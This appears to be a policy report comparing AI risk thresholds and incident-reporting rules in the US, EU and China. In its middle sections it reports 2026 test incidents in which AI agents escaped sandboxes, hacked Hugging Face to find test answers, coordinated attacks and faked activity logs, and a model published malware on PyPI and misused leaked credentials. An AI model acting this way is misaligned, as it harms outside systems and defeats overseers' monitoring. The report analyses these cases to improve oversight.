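Most companies define thresholds in words rather than numbers, though xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science is still developing. That is reasonable, since a good team can allow for an odd test result, but the same flexibility lets a team under pressure to release a product dismiss a result it doesn't like.

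A comparison of three policies in METR's collection shows that the companies' labels are not equivalent either. The OpenAI levels compared here cover only biological and chemical threats, while the other two companies' levels cover all CBRN weapons.

| What the model does | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an expert some help with a known weapon | No threshold | No threshold | Medium |
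| Gives someone with basic technical training substantial help with a known weapon | CBRN-3 | High | High |
| Greatly lowers the barriers to a known weapon for someone with little skill | CBRN-3 | High | Critical |
| Gives experts substantial help with a highly dangerous new weapon | CBRN-4, if it helps a state programme | Critical | Critical |

Anthropic and OpenAI have no separate level for people with little skill, so the third row assumes that a model able to help such people would also help someone with basic training. Microsoft would rate that model Critical, while OpenAI would rate it only High. An official who received a report on such a model from each company could easily conclude that Microsoft's was more dangerous.

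### European tiers and Chinese lines

The EU Code sets the structure of a risk scale and lets companies fill in the details. Signatories define "systemic risk tiers" by what a model can do, and may also include its tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above any the company's model has reached. A company whose model passes the eight-hour hacking threshold would therefore need to have already defined a harder tier, perhaps at forty hours, with matching safeguards.

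Unlike a single threshold, this rule makes companies plan ahead. But each company chooses where to put its next tier and could place it far away. The AI Office would have to notice this by comparing tiers that each company had defined differently.

In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which is voluntary and separate from TC260's framework. It sets two thresholds for each danger it covers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and self-replication. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, developers can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, they should strengthen safeguards and control the release. Beyond the red line, they should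 suspend development, release or both.

When the laboratory applied the scheme to leading models in July 2025, it found that none had crossed a red line. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most of them were already in the yellow zone. If the scheme had only one line, testers would have had to choose between halting a model on weak evidence and letting it through. With the yellow zone, they could recommend a proportionate response.

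### The proposal for a federal hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) names no author and reads more like a politician's platform than a draft law. It argues that nuclear facilities belong to hazard categories with set safeguards, while a handful of AI developers write their own rules. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

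The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, which no federal list since 2023 has named outright. Officials would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan to implement them. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its risk.

Congress may soon need something like this. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Officials would then have to decide which models are dangerous enough to block.

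The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Such comparisons are common in AI policy. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and risky life-science research as "security-critical" sectors. But Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. How well the analogy holds here depends on how the nuclear categories work.

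### How the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities

The Department of Energy's hazard categorization standard, DOE-STD-1027, sorts nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could reach. A category 1 facility could cause significant harm beyond the site. At a category 2 facility the harm could spread across the site, and at a category 3 facility it would stay local. Facilities below category 3 may still hold radioactive material, but they do not need the detailed safety analysis that the department requires of the others.

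Category 1 is mainly for large reactors. For most other buildings, the operator starts by counting what is inside. The standard gives each radioactive substance one threshold quantity for category 2 and a smaller one for category 3. If a building holds several substances, the operator divides the quantity of each (Q) by its threshold (T) and adds the results:

Q<sub>1</sub>/T<sub>1</sub> + Q<sub>2</sub>/T<sub>2</sub> + … + Q<sub>n</sub>/T<sub>n</sub>

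If the sum exceeds 1, the building belongs at least in that category.

As an invented example, suppose a storeroom holds 6 grams of substance A and 100 grams of substance B, and their category 3 thresholds are 10 grams and 200 grams. The sum is 6/10 + 100/200 = 1.1, so the storeroom is in category 3, although neither substance would have put it there alone. If the category 2 thresholds are 1,000 grams and 8,000 grams, the second sum is 0.006 + 0.0125 = 0.0185, far too low for category 2. An operator who wants lighter rules can move 2 grams of substance A to another site, which lowers the category 3 sum to 0.9.

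The addition makes sense because every threshold is based on the same kind of harm. The category 2 quantity of a substance is roughly the amount whose release would give a person 100 metres away a radiation dose of 1 rem, about as much as an abdominal CT scan. Doses add up, so half the threshold quantity of one substance together with half the threshold quantity of another is about as dangerous as the full threshold quantity of either.

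The operator can then refine the result to account for the material's form, since a solid block of metal spreads less easily than powder, and can count two stores separately if no single accident could affect both. But the operator may not lower the result for sprinklers or ventilation filters, because they might fail in the accident. The category reflects what could happen without those systems, and the safety analysis then determines how good they have to be.

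### Biosafety levels

Biologists set containment levels without numerical calculations. The CDC and the National Institutes of Health describe four levels, from ordinary benches for harmless microbes to sealed laboratories for deadly ones with no treatment. A laboratory chooses a level based on how the microbe spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a treatment exists and what the experiment involves. Growing a virus in large amounts may call for a higher level than testing one patient's sample for it.

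A biosafety level depends on the work being done as well as the germ. This approach suits AI rather well, since a model that can run hacking tools is more dangerous than the same model answering questions in a chat window. Anthropic adapted the idea in 2023 for its "AI Safety Levels", so a federal scale for AI would partly derive from a system the government created.

### What would count as material on site?

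The proposal does not specify what officials would measure. Training compute is the easiest to measure, but it has the weaknesses described above. A test score is a more direct measure of the danger. If a model can complete six-hour hacking challenges and the threshold is eight hours, its ratio to the threshold is 0.75.

Adding such ratios together would be a mistake. A model at 0.6 of a biological threshold and 0.5 of a cyber threshold would score 1.1 without having reached either threshold. Addition can also mislead within a category. Making a weapon takes several steps, and failure at any of them ends the attempt. A model that gives excellent advice on four steps out of five may add little danger if the fifth is the one that stops amateurs. A small improvement in its advice on that step could then matter more than all its help with the other four. A federal scale would probably work better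 if it rated each danger separately and applied every safeguard those ratings require.

AI also has no equivalent of the rem, a unit of radiation dose. Nobody has an accepted way to calculate casualties from a test score, so any threshold quantity for a model would rest on expert judgement about what an attacker could do with the model.

If officials followed the nuclear method, they would rate a model as if its safeguards had failed, much as the 2023 order did. Filters that screen a chatbot's answers would not lower the rating, because they are like a nuclear facility's ventilation system. Removing dangerous biology from the training data should lower it, because that is like never accepting the nuclear material. Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the model itself, but users can often get around it. The nuclear standard lets operators exclude material in certain containers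 that have passed severe tests. A regulator could in principle treat refusals the same way, but so far they have been much less robust than those containers.

Open-weight models have no site. A hazard level that required developers to guard the weights or check who is using them would in effect forbid publication. Such a ban might be right for the most dangerous models, but it is a large decision to leave to a technical table, and the proposal does not mention open weights. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" and a definition of acceptable risk among the gaps in regulation.

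Later improvements can make a model more dangerous, and they are harder to track than changes in a stock of radioactive material, which decays at a known rate and whose deliveries an operator can log. METR's example framework deals with this through repeated testing. The developer runs quick tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) doubles, after each later stage of training, and before giving the model new tools. It also normally does a full assessment of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The framework adds a safety margin for uncertainty.

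Such a schedule works while the developer controls the model. After a public release, other people make the improvements and have no duty to report them. Officials would have to rate the model for what it might become, and without a generous safety margin, it could become more dangerous than its rating.

Loss of control is the hardest part of the scale to fill in. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another set of federal proposals, found that metrics for loss of control do not yet exist and that building the necessary methods would take several years. Six months is therefore very optimistic for this category. It would help somewhat to test the draft scale against real incidents. Officials could check what level they would have assigned beforehand to the models that entered outside systems in 2026. If those models would have received the lowest level, the draft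 would need more work. Officials would still have to separate each model's behaviour from the mistakes in the test environment that allowed it to get out.

### The case for a rough public scale

These difficulties do not justify keeping the present system, which is no more precise. It consists of a secret federal cyber threshold and company scales that do not match. Companies can also change their own rules. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), finds that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years, with no external standard to prevent it. ARI campaigns for federal rules, so it has an incentive to stress this record, but a rough federal scale would at least make such retreats visible.

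Federal secrecy causes a similar problem. ARI (2026) complained in an August blueprint that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says that outsiders do not know, among other things, which models the unpublished federal framework covers. Developers cannot easily prepare for criteria they have not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply them evenly.

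According to the proposal, nothing else works without shared standards, because regulators cannot set requirements, examiners cannot enforce them and courts have less to go on when deciding who is liable. Biosafety levels offer some support for this. They leave a great deal to judgement, but an inspector knows roughly what to expect in a level 3 laboratory, which is more than an outsider can yet learn from any AI company's label.

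A public scale could still do harm if its levels were wrong. Developers would aim to stay just below a level that brings expensive requirements, as the storeroom operator did by moving 2 grams. Agencies might also be slow to correct a mistake, whereas all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. Officials could not publish detailed biological test questions, because these might help people who intend harm, and developers could train their models to do well on them. It would be sensible to publish the levels and safeguards, keep the sensitive questions confidential, and let officials revise the tests without a new law.

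Microsoft, a large developer, proposes in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) that governments build on practices already emerging in industry but keep the final say over the requirements, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, went further and asked the government to set mandatory standards and require independent audits.

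The case for a rough scale is strongest for biological weapons, because the companies' thresholds are more alike than their labels. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all set a threshold at the point where a model gives substantial help to someone with basic technical training, and federal officials could adopt that as a first biological level within months. Cyber thresholds will need to be revised more often, but testers already have tasks they can time and score. For loss of control, a provisional level could require closer examination and stronger containment, and officials could put off any automatic ban until they have a test they trust.

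## Sorting incidents by type and severity

Thresholds apply to a model before it has done any harm. After an incident, officials classify the event, usually by its consequences, and that classification determines whether the developer must report it to a government and how soon. The rules had their first serious trial in the summer of 2026, when several companies found that their models had entered other organizations' computers during tests. California officials said the best-known case did not meet the state's reporting threshold. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and it is unclear whether Europe's rules cover tests of unreleased models.

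### The test incidents of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company during a test of how well they could hack. The filters that normally block cyberattacks were switched off, and the models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, worked their way to a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a California hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.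 Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research later examined the records. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions found among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case from January.

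The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta also disclosed an intrusion, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May.

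OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's used a connection that someone had left open. This difference in cause matters a lot to the engineers who have to prevent a repeat, but hardly at all to the companies whose systems the models entered.

### Malware from a test

The case that worried Anthropic most began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model found a document telling the company's new developers to install a software package that did not exist. It then wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software.

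To publish the package, the model needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found a free email service that PyPI accepted. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and the model used leaked credentials from that system to get into one of the company's databases.

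Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet was "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026.

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It revised that judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still believes a properly isolated test would have prevented the incidents. An official who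 filed the case under "configuration error" in July would have had to reclassify it in September.

### California's four kinds of incident

The enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
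- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Only the entry on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. If a foreign state stole the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet used them, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident.

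A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. An agent getting into the controls of a water plant would clearly be an emergency, but if nobody had fallen ill, the 24-hour rule would probably not apply unless the agent had also deceived its developer.

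The report can be brief. It gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a plain description, and it states whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later.

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators on 10 August that the OpenAI case had not met the threshold, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the hearing. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. METR and Redwood's report, which describes faked logs, came out in late August, after Snow had spoken. If the agents faked the logs to get around OpenAI's monitoring, the incident may have been reportable. It would also have had to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic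 risk", a vague condition that the developer is the first to interpret.

### New York's 72 hours

From January 2027, developers covered by New York's RAISE Act will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The law firm Fisher Phillips counts the 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that a reasonable belief is also enough, whereas California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. That difference may matter more than New York's shorter deadline, since a company that has to be certain can delay its report by continuing to investigate.

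A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Reports must contain the same information as California's, based on the list from IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Europe's deadlines by harm

Signatories to the EU Code report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, as the law firm Jones Day (2025) summarizes it. The deadline depends on the harm:

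- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cybersecurity breach, probably because other people can still limit the damage from a breach or a failing power grid if they hear about it quickly.

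A company needs only a reasonable suspicion that its model was responsible to report an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the initial report covers what the company knows at the time and records what is missing. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The full report includes an analysis of the cause and any related patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses, though a near miss does not require its own report.

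### China's emergency guide

In September 2025, TC260 published an emergency response guide for generative AI services. It borrows ten incident categories from GB/T 20986-2023, China's national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. The examples in this table are illustrative and do not come from the guide.

| Category | What it might include at an AI service |
|---|---|
| Malware | A model writes a malicious program and spreads it |
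| Network attack | An intruder breaks into the service or uses it to attack others |
| Data security | Users' conversations leak |
| Information content | The model produces prohibited text or images |
| Equipment or facility failure | Servers break down |
| Operating violation | An employee misuses access to the model |
| Security weakness | Engineers find a flaw that nobody has exploited yet |
| Abnormal behaviour | The network shows unusual access or traffic |
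| Force majeure | A flood cuts power to the data centre |
| Other | Anything that fits none of the above |

None of the ten categories specifically covers loss of control. Even "abnormal behaviour" refers, in the national standard, to irregular activity on a network. A model that escapes its test environment would therefore probably count as a network attack. Responders would learn from that label what is happening to the victims, but not that the attacker is software its own developer can switch off. The category for security weaknesses is more useful because providers can use it to record a danger before it causes damage.

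The guide has four severity levels: particularly major, major, relatively major and general. The underlying standard grades an incident by the importance of the affected system, the loss to its operations and the harm to society. A one-hour outage at a small chatbot company would be a general incident, while the same outage in a system that a province's hospitals depend on could rank much higher.

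The response has four phases: prevention, monitoring, emergency handling and recovery. Suppose a chatbot starts giving users dangerous instructions. During prevention, its provider would have appointed a response team and rehearsed a plan. Monitoring should reveal the problem, perhaps through a sudden rise in blocked answers or complaints. In the emergency phase, the team would restrict the faulty function and preserve the evidence. During recovery, it would find the cause before restoring the service, and correct the plan.

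The guide is voluntary, and the duty to report comes from separate cybersecurity incident rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China brought into force in November 2025. Most network operators have four hours to report an incident rated "relatively major" or worse, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An incident can qualify as relatively major by causing direct losses of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or by exposing the personal data of a million people. California's threshold for catastrophic property damage is more than a thousand times as high as that loss threshold.

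China's National Emergency Response Plan of 2025, which includes AI security incidents, uses the same four grades for emergencies of every kind, and the grade helps decide who takes charge. Provincial authorities generally command the response to the two highest grades, cities handle the third ("relatively major") and counties handle the lowest ("general"). The California, New York and European reporting rules do not link severity to who takes charge, so an official who receives a report still has to work out which agency should lead.

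### The American cyber scale

The US government has graded cyber incidents from 0 to 5 since 2016, when it adopted the scale alongside the directive that divides responsibility between the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Level 0 is for unsubstantiated or inconsequential events. Levels 1 to 4 depend on the expected effect on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence. A level 1 incident is unlikely to affect these, a level 2 incident may affect them, a level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable impact, and a level 4 incident is likely to have a significant impact. Level 5 is for an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or people's lives.

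At level 3 and above, the government treats an incident as significant and forms a group to coordinate the agencies involved. The scale sets no reporting deadline for companies.

The levels depend on what is likely to happen, so officials can give an intrusion a high grade before it has done much damage, which is an advantage over California's definition. However, the scale covers only cyber incidents, so it can't be used to grade a case where a model gives someone useful help with a pathogen. It also considers the attacker's intent, which is awkward when the attacker is a model trying to finish an exercise.

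### The malicious package under each scheme

The table applies each scheme to the Mythos 5 case as if the scheme had been in force and had covered Anthropic. Most entries are interpretations, since no authority has published a classification of the incident.

| Scheme | Type of incident | Severity | Who must be told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not a critical safety incident | No scale | Nobody; Cal OES within 15 days if it did qualify |
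| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not a critical safety incident | No scale | Nobody; the state within 72 hours if it did qualify |
| EU Code | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach, if the rules cover the test | No scale | The AI Office, within 5 days |
| Chinese guide and reporting rules | Malware or network attack, possibly also data security | Probably general, the lowest level | Probably nobody; the provincial internet regulator within 4 hours if relatively major |
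| US cyber scale | Cyber incident | Probably 1, arguably 2 | No deadline |
| Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA | Probably a control incident | The developer's own score | The government and those affected, voluntarily |

The California entry assumes that no injury is known and relies on Anthropic's finding that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. That finding is open to some doubt, because Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no one outside would see its answers, and analysis of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements did not always match its internal state. This evidence falls well short of the SB 53 standard, which requires that the model deceive Anthropic in order to defeat its monitoring.

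The European entry is the least certain. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic meant to run a closed exercise but ended up running it on the open internet, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as real-world testing.

Under the federal guidance, a control incident requires significant uninstructed actions. Anthropic had told the model to hack something and had not specified which systems were off limits, so the model was arguably following instructions. But distributing malware to strangers goes so far beyond the exercise that "uninstructed" seems the better description. On the American cyber scale, level 1 fits the known damage. One could argue for level 2 because the victim was a security company and much of the world's software depends on PyPI.

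Anthropic identified the incident on 24 July, notified the affected organizations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. If the deadlines had run from 24 July, a report would have been due in New York on 27 July, in the EU on 29 July and in California on 8 August. The public account came nine days before the California deadline and one day after the EU deadline.

All these deadlines depend on somebody noticing the incident, so a 72-hour limit achieves little if the developer does not check its logs for seven months. Anthropic's January case went undetected until August, and the two affected organizations that the company had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either.

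### What companies have filed

There is almost no public data on incidents reported under these laws. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. He replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave no number. He also acknowledged that the known incidents had been disclosed voluntarily. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

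The first official figures may come from California. The state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires Cal OES to send the legislature a report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on the incidents it has reviewed. The public cannot obtain the underlying filings through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the legislators' version may leave out what companies call trade secrets. New York will have no filings until its law takes effect, and the EU Code does not provide for a public register.

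A low count from California could mean that little went wrong, that companies did not report what did, or that the definition left out most of what happened. The summer's events make the last explanation quite likely. Kyla Guru of Anthropic also told the hearing that one of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about such models.

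### When a near miss ranks low

Anthropic's own accounts show that the most harmful incident may not be the one that gives the most warning of future danger. In July, the company said the incident with the most serious impact was one in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. But when Anthropic assessed the models' behaviour in September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 had become much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In a simulated exercise with similar flaws, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

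A scale based on damage would rank the Opus case higher, although the Mythos case was the better warning of what might happen next. The damage from the malicious package also depended on factors unrelated to the model, such as how quickly PyPI removed it and who installed it. If the same package had stayed online for a week, it might have caused a national emergency.

Reports of near misses also help other developers. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found three intrusions within a day. No law required OpenAI to publish what it knew, and if it had stayed quiet, Anthropic might have kept using the misconfigured environment.

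The objection to reporting every near miss is that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but none proved as serious as the four incidents already known. Cal OES told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treats sorting incident information as one of California's main design choices, but also concludes that the state will need to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

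An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, since replaced, contained a workable answer. It counted certain events as safety incidents even if they had harmed nobody, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which would have excluded most of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The Mythos 5 case would probably have qualified.

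A government could give each incident two grades, one for the harm it did and one for what it revealed about the model. The first would determine how urgently to help the victims, and the second whether testers should re-examine the model and whether other developers need a warning. The second grade would be more subjective, and companies would have a reason to keep it low, so someone outside the company should be able to revise it.

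California is moving towards broader reporting. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations in November, including expanded reporting of safety incidents. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill, AB 1, that would lower the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 50 people to one death or serious injury. The bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The disclosure requirement would improve early warning more than the lower casualty figure, because none of the summer's known incidents is reported to have injured anyone.

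## How standards bodies refine the categories

Incident reports arrive too late to help a developer decide what to test. The 2023 order listed "powerful offensive cyber operations" as a danger, but a developer cannot test a model for that without knowing who the attacker is, what the attacker wants and which parts of the work the model would do. Standards bodies fill in these details. The main American attempt was NIST AI 800-1, a set of voluntary guidelines for developers of dual-use foundation models.

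The order had told the Commerce Department to write guidance on red-teaming such models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. It published a much longer second draft under the same title in January 2025.

### From a definition to seven objectives

The institute started from the order's definition but changed the list of dangers. It added sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of real people, which the order's three examples do not mention. It gave much less attention to the evasion of human control, because the guidelines deal only with deliberate misuse. The 2024 draft listed aiding "deception and obfuscation" among the possible misuses, but the 2025 draft dropped it from the examples, and a footnote excludes accidental harms. An agent that broke out of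 a test on its own would therefore fall outside the guidelines, even though the glossary still reprints the order's full definition.

The 2025 draft sets developers seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of each deployment.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
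7. Disclose how the organization manages misuse risk.

For each objective, the institute suggests practices, recommends ways to carry them out and gives examples of documents that would show whether the developer had done so. These documents help outsiders because the objectives are broad. An auditor cannot easily check whether a company has "identified" its risks, but can ask for its list of threat profiles and its reasons for thinking the list is complete.

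Before training a model, the developer looks for "proxy models", which are models already in use that probably have similar abilities, and collects evidence of how people have misused them. It then writes the threat profiles, each describing a harmful task, the people who might attempt it, how they would use the model and how harm would result. In 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked developers to identify the actor, the task and the worrying ability. In 2025, it also asked them to set out the whole chain of tasks leading to harm and to judge how much the model would help with each.

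Threat profiles are an improvement because a model often helps with only some of the steps that lead to harm. They also keep developers from treating an ability as a single danger. A criminal group and a state might both use a model to find software flaws, but they would choose different targets and have different resources, so the institute gives them separate profiles. Developers can use a profile to decide what to test, but it is narrower than the threat classes that emergency planners need and doesn't specify a lead agency.

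### Marginal risk

The guidelines apply only to the risk that a model adds, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls marginal risk. A developer compares its model with the tools that attackers already have, including other AI models.

For rare disasters, the institute suggests multiplying the harm by the increase in its likelihood. If an attack would cost $10 billion and a model raises its yearly likelihood from 1% to 1.5%, the marginal risk is 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million a year. These figures are invented, and real estimates would be far less certain.

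That method works poorly for common crimes, since nobody can estimate the likelihood of every fraud or break-in. For these, the institute recommends starting with the harm a type of attack already causes and asking how the model would increase it. A model can increase harm in three ways. Automation lets each attacker attempt more attacks, attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility lets more people attack.

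In the draft's example of automation, a model takes over a task that occupies 20% of the time an attack requires. An attack that took 100 hours now takes 80, so the attacker can attempt 100/80 = 1.25 times as many. If the harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk is 25% of the existing harm. If the model also made each attempt 10% more likely to succeed and attracted 20% more attackers, the total would be 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.65 times the existing harm.

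The institute warns that real effects are rarely this simple. Extra attacks may achieve less because the easiest victims have already been hit, or cheaper attacks may attract many more criminals. The calculation is most useful for making a developer state its assumptions, so that someone who knows more about crime can dispute them.

Choosing a baseline is harder. OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed baseline of 2021, while the institute's baseline moves with each new release. Ten successive models that each add 10% would raise the total harm to about 2.6 times its original level, though none would add much by itself. The institute's approach also has merit, because holding back a model does little good if criminals can download an equally capable one. Developers could reasonably report results against both baselines, using today's tools to decide on a particular release and a fixed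 year to track how much the danger has grown.

### A threat profile from start to finish

Suppose a developer is planning a model good at programming and research. Reports suggest that criminals use similar models to prepare extortion, so the developer writes a profile of a moderately skilled gang that breaks into hospital networks, locks the records and demands payment. The case and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the 2025 draft.

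| Task | What the gang can do already | What the model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Choose victims | Research hospitals one at a time | Automation: research many at once |
| Get into a network | Use familiar methods, which often fail | Attainment: a higher success rate |
| Lock the important records | Rely on one experienced member | Accessibility: guidance for less experienced members |
| Collect the payment | Use an established route | Very little |

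The harm includes lost money, cancelled operations and injured patients. The developer estimates that gangs of this kind cause $400 million in losses a year. Before AI, an attack took 100 hours, including 20 hours of research on the victim, and the new model could do all of that research. This suggests that losses would rise by 25%, or $100 million a year.

The developer then learns that the gangs already use a downloadable model that does half the research. An attack now takes them 90 hours and would take 80 with the new model, so they could attempt 90/80 = 1.125 times as many attacks. The marginal risk from automation falls to $50 million. The developer repeats this calculation for the other two effects and keeps a separate estimate of injuries, which it does not want to convert into dollars.

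Next, the developer matches safeguards to the profile. It decides to verify the identity of anyone who wants the model's advanced cyber functions and to watch for accounts that research many hospitals. It also considers whether this gang could steal the model's weights. The gang probably couldn't, but a state might, so the developer writes another profile for a state attacker.

Once the model exists, the developer runs cheap tests first. If the model clearly lacks the abilities in the table, the developer can stop. Otherwise it runs more expensive, realistic trials on an isolated copy of a hospital network. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. The institute recommends giving the team at least as much information as an attacker would have, and making its task easier if it has less time or money than the gang.

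If a red team gets around a model's filters in two days, the filters offer little protection, so the developer strengthens and retests them, limits the release, or delays it. The developer should also leave a margin of safety, because attackers can keep looking for new ways around the filters after release.

After release, automated systems flag suspicious accounts and people check the most serious cases. If they find that gangs are mostly using the model to negotiate payments, the last row of the table was wrong, and the developer has to correct the profile and share the finding with other companies. The developer also publishes its general method and results but withholds details that would help the gangs.

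The weakest step is probably the estimate of existing harm. Many victims of extortion never report it, so the developer has to combine the cases it knows about with experts' guesses. The institute concedes that methods for assessing cyber misuse are still at an early stage.

### The additions of January 2025

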